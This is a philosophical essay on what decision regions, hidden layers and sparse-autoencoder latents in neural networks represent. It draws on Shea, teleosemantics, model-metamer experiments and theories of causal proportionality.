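Shea thinks it is clear that the people who build the network decide what a region of the output layer represents. They can't train the network without a standard for counting errors, and under that standard one output already means "cat". If the network puts a fur coat or a dog in the "cat" region, that is therefore an error, however often it happens.

Engineers measure accuracy this way, and it works well for final labels. But it takes a region's content from people's intentions without explaining how those intentions get their content. It also doesn't apply directly to hidden layers, which nobody labels, or to networks trained without labels. And it makes content independent of how the network works. If the designers swapped the names "cat" and "dog", the content of both regions would change while the weights and vectors stayed the same.

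Frances Egan accepts a similar consequence for neuroscience. In her view, when a scientist says a brain state represents a face, the scientist has picked the face from the many things the state correlates with because it suits the purpose of the explanation. She considers the description a gloss on the theory, not part of it. This is a reasonable view of labels, but anyone who accepts it can't use content to explain why a network fails on new photographs.

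### Information carried in training

Another option is to count only the correlations that held during training. The region means "cat" if photographs of cats landed there in training, and a fur coat that lands there later is misclassified. Shea points out that this approach may still depend on the designers' intentions, because the designers chose the training photographs.

It also has trouble with mistakes made during training. If three dogs still land in the "cat" region when training ends, a strict reading gives the content "cat or one of these three dogs". Azhar claims a new solution to this disjunction problem, based on a precise definition of informational content. On this account, a region represents the single class most closely tied to it by mutual information, so a few misclassified inputs don't add an "or" to the content.

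The rule works only if the list of possible classes leaves out disjunctions. In Azhar's example, region 1 holds all five inputs from class 1 and one stray input from class 2, and class 1 scores 0.368. If we add the artificial class "class 1 or this stray input", it fits the region perfectly and scores 0.442 by the same formula, so under the rule the region represents the disjunction instead of class 1.

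Shea excludes such classes by allowing only natural properties, roughly those that could appear in laws of nature. Suppose one cluster holds all the red samples and another all the blue ones. Shea imagines someone mischievously suggesting that the red cluster means "red or blue or green or yellow" and the blue cluster means "red or blue or green or purple". Each description is true of every sample in its cluster, and the two descriptions differ.

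Blue samples also fit this example's description of the red cluster, so one could reject the description for failing to distinguish the clusters. "Red or yellow" and "blue or purple" would make a stronger example. If the training set had no yellow or purple samples, each description would be true of one cluster and false of the other, and only the restriction to natural properties would exclude them.

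Shea bases the restriction partly on Nelson Goodman's property "grue". In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but nobody expects the emeralds found after that date to be blue. Only some properties support predictions about new cases. Shea borrows an explanation from the philosopher Ruth Millikan: if one cat likes fish, others probably do too, because cats are related by descent. No such connection links cats with horses in poor light. Shea leaves a full account of natural properties to metaphysics.

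The restriction removes artificial disjunctions, but it doesn't help when the rival content is also natural, like a kind of fur or a kind of light. The usual example is the tank detector that learned to respond to morning light instead of camouflaged tanks.

Shea takes this anecdote from a 1993 book by Andy Clark and notes that the researchers at the Stanford Research Institute evidently didn't think the failure worth publishing. There are no figures to check, so the anecdote is best treated as a thought experiment. In the original batch, tanks and morning light always occurred together, so the "tank" region carried the same information about both.

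The same difficulty affects experiments on hidden layers. Researchers can find the directions in a layer's vectors that predict a property, remove them, and check whether the network performs worse. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding argued in 2023 that one such method, iterative null space projection, can't separate the content a researcher has in mind from confounding content. With the original tank photographs, removing whatever predicts tanks would also remove whatever predicts the morning.

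Fodor's solution was to ask which correlations depend on which. Horses cause the "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs didn't cause it, horses wouldn't either, but dogs could still cause it if horses didn't, so the state's content is "dog". Shea objects that, in a trained network, this dependence exists only because somebody trained the network to respond to dogs, so Fodor has described a feature of content without explaining where content comes from.

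The tank detector makes this objection more pressing, because the link between tanks and the label "tank" and the link between morning light and that label depend on each other. With the trained weights held fixed, tanks produce the label only because of the morning light, which suggests that the content is "morning". But the light came to produce the label only because people had labelled the photographs by whether they showed tanks, which suggests that the content is "tank".

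### What the state is for

Teleosemantics, a family of theories associated especially with Millikan, holds that a state's content depends on its function. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to, because hearts were selected for pumping. Similarly, a state represents what it was selected to indicate or to help the system respond to. Evolution does this selecting in animals, and training can do it in a network. On this view, when a fur coat produces an output in the "cat" region, the output fails to perform its function.

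Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment is a well-known problem for the classical theory. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a living person. It behaves just like the original but has no history, so on the classical theory its states represent nothing. Similarly, a random number generator could happen to produce the weights of a trained network. The copy would label every photograph exactly as the trained network does, but on the classical theory none of its regions would mean "cat".

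In a 2018 response described by Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but says Swampman can acquire them by learning from feedback until his successes and failures form stable patterns. The lucky copy can't learn if its weights stay fixed. But on Shea's account functions can also come from design, so the copy might acquire contents if engineers found that it recognised cats and installed it in a wildlife camera for that reason.

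Training doesn't always determine a single function. In the tank case, "there is a tank" and "it is morning" would have earned the same reward on every training photograph. A defender of the theory can reply that the answers earned rewards because of the tanks, since the labels recorded whether there was a tank. This reply is plausible, but it again relies on the purposes of the people who labelled the photographs. Landau and Keren also stress the parts of a system that use a state. If an army connects the output to a tank alarm, that is a further reason to interpret the output as "tank".

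Suppose the detector labels a morning photograph of an empty field "tank".

| What fixes the content | Content of the region | Is the label an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever lands in the region | "one of the photographs that end up here" | no |
| Designers' labels | "a tank" | yes |
| Information in the original photographs | "a tank" or "morning light" | undecided |
| Function acquired in training | "a tank", if the reason for the reward counts | yes |

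"A tank" is the better content for the final label, because under that reading the network's failure counts as an error. But it doesn't explain the failure, which happened because the network was sensitive to light. By Shea's conditions, the network's hidden clusters didn't even represent the light, because they didn't help it classify new photographs correctly.

### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

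A region can admit far more than horses in poor light. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't distinguish, such as two mixtures of wavelengths that look the same shade of yellow. Researchers have used them to study colour perception and peripheral vision, and now study them in artificial networks too (Zanca, 2025).

Networks have metamers because their layers can discard differences between inputs. A rectified linear unit turns every negative total into zero, so totals of −1 and −5 have the same effect on later layers. Different inputs can also produce the same weighted sum. In a feedforward network, once a layer gives two inputs the same vector, no later layer can separate them.

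In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues deliberately created metamers for networks. They recorded the activation vector that a natural image or sound produced at one stage of a network. They then adjusted a white-noise input in small steps until it produced nearly the same vector at that stage. They kept the result only if the two vectors matched far better than those of random pairs of natural examples and the network gave both inputs the same label.

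In the first experiment, 22 people sorted natural images and metamers from five object-recognition networks into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. People were less accurate on metamers from later stages of the networks, and close to guessing on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Their answers for late stages showed no reliable pattern. A second experiment, with 21 people and five networks trained on larger datasets, gave similar results. Results were also similar when 20 people listened to metamers of speech and chose from 793 words.

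These networks are now several years old, but they weren't poor for their time. Four of the first five ranked between first and eleventh on a benchmark for predicting brain activity.

Feather and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for why people can't recognise these metamers. Networks often rely on texture more than people do, so they tested two networks trained on restyled images that make texture less useful. People found these networks' metamers just as hard to recognise, which suggests that "cat-like texture" doesn't describe the images that map to such a region either. Four networks trained without labels also had unrecognisable metamers at late stages, so the labels weren't the cause.

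Measuring a vector's distance from the training data wouldn't detect metamers, because a metamer's vector is almost identical to a natural image's. Detecting them would require examining an earlier layer or the image itself.

If a region means every input that the network maps to it, then "cat" in such a network means "cat or any of these noise-like images", and nobody could list all of those images. Theories that base a region's meaning on labels or training avoid this result. Under them, "cat" is the wrong label for the noise-like images, because those images weren't in the training set and don't show cats.

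### Changing the picture but not the answer

Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues showed in 2019 that an image can change into a recognisable picture of something else while a network's answer stays the same. They used reversible networks, which lose no information and so can run backwards, from output to image. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, so a reversible network turns it into 784 numbers. Ten are the class scores, and the other 774 have no effect on the label.

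Jacobsen and colleagues kept the class scores of one image, replaced the remaining numbers with those of another, and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had the scores of the first. A digit that anyone would read as a 7 could have exactly the scores of a 3. The method worked on almost any image in MNIST and in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues also proposed a change to the training objective that made networks harder to manipulate in this way.

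This is the reverse of the better-known adversarial example, in which a change too small for people to notice changes the label the network gives an image. The usual defence is to train the network to keep the same label when an image changes by less than a set amount. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that too much of this training makes a network ignore changes that matter.

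Suppose a network must keep its label for an image under every change of size 3 or less, measured by the ordinary distance between two lists of pixel values. Turning six pixels from white (0) to black (1) is a change of √6, or about 2.4. If those six pixels add the stroke that turns a 1 into a 7, the network must still label the resulting 7 as a 1.

In Feather and colleagues' experiments, however, training against adversarial examples made metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural images. The improvement didn't seem to depend on how well a network resisted small changes. Among 25 networks trained this way, the correlation between that resistance and how recognisable the metamers were was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. A network can therefore resist small changes well without ignoring the same differences that people ignore.

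### Two "cat" regions

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The 28 others generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. An image that one network labels "cat" may therefore lie outside the "cat" regions of most others, even though they all label ordinary cat photographs correctly. The metamers that other networks recognised were also the easiest for people to recognise. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that people and other networks do not.

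Suppose two wildlife cameras use different networks. Both label cats correctly, but the first also labels foxes "cat" at night, and the second also labels stuffed toys "cat". In the first network, a cat and a night-time fox get the same answer because their output vectors lie in the same decision region. The readout doesn't determine whether "cat" has the same content in both networks.

If the designers' labels or the function acquired in training determine what a region represents, "cat" means the same in both networks, and they make different mistakes. If a region represents whatever lands in it, "cat" means "cat or night-time fox" in the first network and "cat or stuffed toy" in the second, and neither network is ever wrong. The first description is better for the same reason as in the tank case. A person who often mistakes foxes for cats means the same thing by "cat" as other people do,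 but has false beliefs about foxes. The owner of the cameras still needs to know which photographs land in each region, because swapping the networks would change which ones the cameras keep.

Individual people might also have metamers that others don't share. Feather and colleagues couldn't test this because their method requires access to all of a system's internal states. They doubt that such differences are unavoidable, since changes in training and design reduced them in networks. *MAME* describes a way to use people's judgements to guide a search for human metamers.

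In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", that as models grow, they arrange their inputs in more similar ways because they all approximate one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that such similarity leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. Two tank detectors could arrange their inputs identically, and it would still be unclear whether they represent tanks or morning light. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more chances for accidental matches. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

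### Different routes to one region

A metamer's vectors match those of its natural image from a chosen stage onwards, but Feather and colleagues found that the vectors at earlier stages generally differed. Two inputs can therefore reach the same vector after different earlier processing, so they may get the same answer for different reasons.

We can easily check this with the toy network used earlier to explain linear regions. Its cat score is max(0, x) + max(0, y), and its dog score is always 1. Let x be the evidence for pointed ears and y the evidence for fur. Suppose that covering the ears in a photograph lowers x to 0 if it was positive.

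| Input (x, y) | Hidden vector | Cat score | Label | Label with the ears covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 3 | cat | dog |
| (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | 3 | cat | cat |

Both inputs give the scores (3, 1), so their answers are the same under any test applied to the output. But the ears cause that answer for the top input, while the fur causes it for the bottom one.

A spline code records which units are on, so these routes have the codes 10 and 01. In a large network, we would need to group codes before they could count as reasons. Black and colleagues suggest that some units may tend to be in the same state for photographs with something in common, such as sunny weather. They consider whether this happens a major open question for their approach.

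If an input can reach the "cat" region through either pointed ears or fur, the region seems to mean "pointed ears or fur", the kind of disjunction that Shea excludes. "Cat" is still the better content if being a cat explains why both features helped in training, and here it does, because cats have pointed ears and fur.

The tank detector would be different if it had one route for the outlines of tanks and another for morning light. Outlines would predict the label because tanks were present, but light would predict it only because of when the photographers took their pictures. A morning photograph of an empty field would take the light route and get the wrong label. If the field contained a tank completely hidden by branches, the photograph would take the same route and get the right label only by luck.

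## How fine-grained should an explanation of a network's answer be?

Suppose someone asks why a network printed "cat" for a photograph when its output was vector A, with logits (4, 1, 0). One could answer that the vector was exactly (4, 1, 0), that it lay in the "cat" region, or that it lay in either the "cat" or the "dog" region. The exact numbers seem too detailed, because countless other vectors would have produced the same label. The answer "either region" is too vague, because the label could then have been "dog".

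### The pigeon that pecks at red

Philosophers call a cause proportional if it is neither more nor less specific than its effect requires. Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in 1992 with the example of a pigeon called Sophie, as James Woodward recounts in the blog post *Proportionality* (2021). Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and no others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo holds that she pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one. Saying that she pecked because the target had some colour would be too broad, because she ignores green targets.

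According to the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, Yablo later stated the test in terms of screening off. A property C screens off a property C* from an effect if the effect would still have happened had C been present without C*. Redness screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet. Being coloured doesn't screen off redness, because she wouldn't have pecked at a coloured target that wasn't red. A proportional cause screens off all its more specific versions and isn't screened off by any more general version.

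For vector A, being in the "cat" region corresponds to being red, and being exactly (4, 1, 0) corresponds to being scarlet. If the vector had been elsewhere in the region, the label would still have been "cat", so the region screens off the exact vector.

Woodward puts a similar idea in terms of variables. Once the coarse variable has its value, further detail makes no difference to the effect. If R(v) is the region that contains vector v, and E(v) is the effect of setting the layer to v, this means that

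E(v) = E(w) whenever R(v) = R(w).

Causal abstraction imposes much the same requirement on a grouping of states. Woodward gives the example of a thin gas in a comment on *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* by David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo. The gas's temperature and pressure capture virtually everything about its molecules' positions and momenta that matters for its other thermodynamic properties.

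"The vector was (4, 1, 0)" may still be a true explanation even if another vector would have given the same label. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober describe a function that gives Y = 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X was 3, it seems wrong to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6 merely because 22 would have done so too. Woodward (2021), in chapter 8 of *Causation with a Human Face*, accordingly treats proportionality as a matter of degree and not as a condition for truth. According to the blog post, an explanation of the label would be false if it implied that any vector other than A would have changed the label. If it merely left out that B would also have given "cat", it would be true but incomplete.

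Woodward's recent version of proportionality no longer penalises extra detail. Kinney and Lombrozo illustrate this with a light bulb that can be controlled by an on-off switch or by a ten-position dial, five of whose positions turn it on. Both variables are maximally proportional because each gives complete control of the bulb. By the same reasoning, a list of every logit vector with its label is as proportional as the three regions. The two also tie on a measure based on information. If the three labels are equally common, learning the region provides log2(3), or about 1.58, bits about the label, and learning the exact vector provides no more. This version of proportionality therefore permits an explanation by region, but we need some other reason to prefer it to the list, such as its simplicity.

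### A label and a bet

Now suppose a betting program reads the softmax values. It can buy a ticket that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if the photograph shows a cat, and it buys whenever the softmax values give a positive expected profit. For A, the expected profit is 94 − 70 = 24 cents, so the program buys. For B, whose value for "cat" is 0.51, the expected profit is 51 − 70 = −19 cents, so the program does not buy. The "cat" region is too coarse to explain the purchase, because A and B both lie in it.

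The regions are also too fine in one respect. The program declines for both B and C, although B's label is "cat" and C's is "dog". The program's response depends only on whether the value for "cat" is above 0.70. This condition splits the "cat" region and groups its less confident part with the "dog" and "car" regions.

Other bets require grouping the vectors differently. The table adds vector D, which has the same value for "cat" as B but "car" as its runner-up. In the third row, the program buys one ticket for each percentage point that the value for "cat" is above the price.

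| Effect to explain | A | B | C | D | Proportional cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | cat | cat | dog | cat | the decision region |
| Buys a cat ticket at 70 cents? | yes | no | no | no | whether the value for "cat" is above 0.70 |
| Number of cat tickets at 40 cents | 54 | 11 | 2 | 11 | how far the value for "cat" is above 0.40 |
| Buys a dog ticket at 30 cents? | no | yes | yes | no | whether the value for "dog" is above 0.30 |

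None of these bets requires the full vector. Even the program that varies its number of tickets treats B and D alike.

### Does the choice of variables do the work?

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) argues that proportionality favours redness only if one has already excluded awkward variables. In Woodward's framework, a cause is a variable with at least two values, so "scarlet" needs a contrast. If the contrast is "not scarlet", the explanation wrongly implies that crimson would have stopped Sophie from pecking. But if the contrast is cyan, scarlet leads to a peck and cyan doesn't, so each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect. That was Woodward's standard at the time, and "red or not red" does no better by it. A variable whose only values are the vectors A and C also meets the standard, because A gives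 "cat" and C gives "dog".

Franklin-Hall argues that a cause variable should not have to cover every way in which the effect might come about or fail to, a requirement she calls exhaustivity. Sophie might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. The most exhaustive cause is then "a red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation", which hardly explains why she pecked. The same problem arises for the printed label, where the most exhaustive cause might be "a vector in the 'cat' region, or a printer stuck on the word 'cat', or a technician typing it by hand".

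Woodward also values stability, which means that a causal relation holds under many background conditions. Franklin-Hall shows that this does not rule out the long list. Each item needs its own conditions, since Sophie needs light to see the target and may need moving air to smell the food, but one can write these conditions into the items, as in "a red target in good light, or food in moving air". The resulting list is as stable as a law of physics and explains even less than the original list.

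Something else must therefore restrict the variables. Franklin-Hall considers allowing only metaphysically natural properties, or only variables that people can currently manipulate, and is wary of both. The list of natural properties might be copied from whatever scientists already use, and the right level of explanation shouldn't depend on which instruments exist.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that exhaustivity is only sometimes a virtue. On Woodward's theory, the aim of an explanation is to identify changes that would have altered the outcome. "Red rather than not red" covers the change in "scarlet rather than cyan", because turning the target cyan is one way to make it not red, and it also covers many other changes. But the long list loses information. It leaves open the possibility that Sophie pecked because of a tickle, so it doesn't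 imply that changing the colour alone would have stopped her.

Scarlet and crimson are alternatives, since one target can't be both all over, whereas a red target and a tickle can occur together. Blanchard therefore counts wider coverage as an improvement only when it adds alternatives. A further principle counts against listing a factor, such as the tickle, if changing it on that occasion would have made no difference.

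This reply works well for a layer of a network, because the layer's possible vectors are alternatives to each other. Widening the cause from A to the whole "cat" region adds information about other vectors. Adding the stuck printer to the cause loses the information that changing the vector alone would have changed the label. The region is therefore the better explanation, and we can conclude this without deciding which properties are natural.

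However, this result depends on treating the layer as one variable. In the toy network with one hidden unit for pointed ears and one for fur, the label is "cat" when their levels add up to more than 1. Suppose a photograph gives the hidden vector (3, 0). If each unit is a separate variable, both can be high at once, so their high levels are not alternatives. Blanchard's further principle then favours "the ears unit was high" over "the ears unit or the fur unit was high", because changing the fur unit alone would not have changed the label. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* raises the similar worry that Blanchard's criterion may count many ordinary causes as disjunctive.

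Franklin-Hall's objection therefore still holds in a weaker form. The choice of variables no longer determines the explanation by itself, but it still determines whether the explanation cites the region or the ears. Both explanations are correct, but the region is more useful to someone comparing vectors, and the ears are more useful to someone deciding what to change in the photograph.

Another reply to Franklin-Hall is to prefer causes that are cohesive, meaning that their instances resemble one another. The survey raises the question of whether a cohesive region must be convex, so that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, or merely connected, so that some path inside it joins them. In the toy network's input space, the "cat" region is connected but not convex. The inputs (2, −5) and (−5, 2) both have a cat score of 2 and get the label "cat", but their midpoint,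 (−1.5, −1.5), has a score of 0 and gets "dog". The region is therefore a good cause if cohesion requires only connectedness, but a bad one if it requires convexity. In the logit layer, the region is convex, so it meets both standards.

Cohesion also depends on which similarities count. Michael Strevens takes them from fundamental physics, while Brian Weatherson, whom the survey quotes, takes them from the science that gives the explanation. For a network, we could likewise compare states by their distance in state space or by what later layers do with them.

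### A fact about the network or about the question?

Once someone has specified the effect and the variables, the right grain depends on the network and whatever is connected to it. People's interests influence whether they want the label or the bet explained, but not whether replacing A with B changes either one. The bet is as real an event as the printed label, and it needs a finer explanation even if nobody asks for one.

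Kinney and Lombrozo argue that interests also determine how much relevant detail an explanation may drop. If one brand of cigarettes causes slightly more lung cancer than others, "smoking causes lung cancer" leaves out a real difference. But someone who only wants to avoid cancer may not care, because the advice is still not to smoke at all. Kinney's 2019 analysis judges whether the finer detail matters by how much someone would pay to learn it before acting.

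One can apply this test to a person who bets on what photographs show, although the output vector is only evidence of a photograph's content, not a cause of it. The calibrated network labelled 2,000 photographs "cat", half with a softmax value of 0.94 and half with 0.51, and 72.5 per cent of the 2,000 show cats.

- **At 70 cents a ticket,** someone who knows only the label should buy every time, for an average profit of 2.5 cents per photograph. Someone who also knows the softmax value should buy only at 0.94, which gives 24 cents on half the photographs, or 12 cents on average. The extra detail is worth 9.5 cents per photograph.
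- **At 40 cents a ticket,** both people should buy every time, and both make an average of 32.5 cents. The extra detail is worth nothing.

The network and its outputs are the same in both cases, so the price alone determines whether the label is detailed enough. Woodward accepts that proportionality serves human purposes, such as control, but denies that it depends on particular people's interests. His view is right when the omitted detail makes no difference to the effect. When it makes some difference, as here, how much detail one can ignore depends on the decision.

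### Coarse-graining in brains and networks

The need to ignore detail is also relevant to realism about vehicles. Mace questions the realist argument that, because researchers keep finding the same neural pattern even with different instruments, the pattern is probably not an artefact of any one method.

Mace objects that researchers can find the same pattern again only by coarse-graining. For example, in animals genetically altered so that active nerve cells glow green, no two groups of glowing cells match in every detail. It is unclear whether a match requires the same positions, the same connections or the same targets elsewhere in the brain. In practice, researchers coarse-grain by smoothing recordings over time or by averaging over many electrodes or a group of animals. They have to do this even to match two recordings made from one animal with one instrument.

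Better tools don't solve the problem by themselves, because we can't check that a tool detects real vehicles without already knowing which patterns are vehicles. Manipulating cells doesn't solve it either. Activating a group of cells may change an animal's behaviour, but current methods are too imprecise to establish which property of the group caused the change.

Mace adapts Shea's four requirements for typing vehicles to brains, and concludes that coarse-graining is good scientific practice because it lets researchers discover what groups of cells can do. But it may lump different vehicles together, remove details that the brain uses, or create a pattern that the brain never uses to carry information. So finding a coarse-grained pattern repeatedly is not enough to show that it is a real vehicle.

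Part of this argument doesn't apply to artificial networks. Researchers can record every activation level as the computer stores it, and replace one vector with another while changing nothing else. Geiger and colleagues imagine having this kind of access to a brain, and note that many authors have thought we would still be far from understanding it. Researchers who study networks already have this access, and they still disagree about whether the vehicles are units, directions, clusters or regions.

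Even exact recordings need to be coarse-grained. Two photographs of cats almost never give identical vectors, so they can share a vehicle only if we ignore some of the difference. Comparing two networks requires even more abstraction, because their units don't correspond. Mace's problem of choosing a measure of similarity therefore still applies, although the problem of blurred measurements largely doesn't.

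A realist can answer that networks coarse-grain their own states. The highest-score readout gives A and B the same label whether or not a researcher observes it, and hidden layers also discard differences between vectors. A grouping based on which differences later stages ignore is not an artefact of the researcher's averaging, and researchers can test it by swapping vectors. This meets Mace's demand for something more than repeated detection.

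The label and the 70-cent bet group the same vectors differently, so a realist who gives this answer has to accept several overlapping sets of vehicles, one for each way the system uses the layer. This seems acceptable, just as one target can really be both red and scarlet. The answer is stronger for decision regions than for clusters, because every vector in a region has exactly the same effect on the label. Later layers may treat the vectors in a cluster only roughly alike, and someone then has to decide how much difference to allow.

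### Features that split

Mace's worry about manufactured patterns applies more directly to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fn·dn

Here x is the activation vector, each d is a direction, and each f is how strongly that direction is active. A latent is a direction together with its level of activity. Training penalises activity, so most levels are zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each active latent is a feature with a single meaning, but they have to choose n, the number of latents, in advance.

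The choice of granularity affects which features researchers find. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) describes an example from Bricken et al. (2023). A small autoencoder had one latent for base64, a code that writes computer data as ordinary characters. A larger autoencoder had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text, an effect called feature splitting.

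Leask and colleagues developed stitching to test whether larger autoencoders get closer to the network's basic features, as splitting alone might suggest. Stitching compares autoencoders of different sizes by moving latents between them. They found that some of the larger autoencoder's latents were more complex, not more basic, because they had come from several latents in the smaller one.

A simple calculation shows why training can favour such combinations. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the vector for a blue square is their sum. A small autoencoder can represent it with both latents at level 1, for a total activity of 2. A larger one can include a separate "blue square" latent, whose direction also has length 1 and lies halfway between them. This latent alone can represent the vector at level √2, or about 1.41. If the penalty is proportional to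 total activity, it is lower with the combined latent, even if the original network never processes blue squares as a special category.

Leask and colleagues also trained meta-autoencoders, which break down the directions of another autoencoder's latents in the same way. Many latents were combinations of a few simpler parts. They conclude that sparse autoencoders don't find a canonical set of units, meaning a single, complete set whose members can't be broken down further.

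One can't count a network's contents by counting latents, because the number of latents depends partly on n. But the contents may still be real. The same character can be both part of a base64 string and a digit, so the coarse latent for base64 and the finer one for digits can both accurately describe it. The failure of this method also doesn't show that networks have no basic units, since a different method might find them.

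Proportionality suggests a way to choose between the coarse and the fine latent to explain a given effect. In a language model, one could replace the contribution of the "digit" latent with that of the "letter" latent and see what changes. If the model still continues the text in base64, the coarse latent is enough to explain why it did so. If the probabilities of particular next characters change, explaining those probabilities requires the finer latents. If nothing changes, the autoencoder's distinction describes the activation vectors, but the model doesn't use it, at least in this case.
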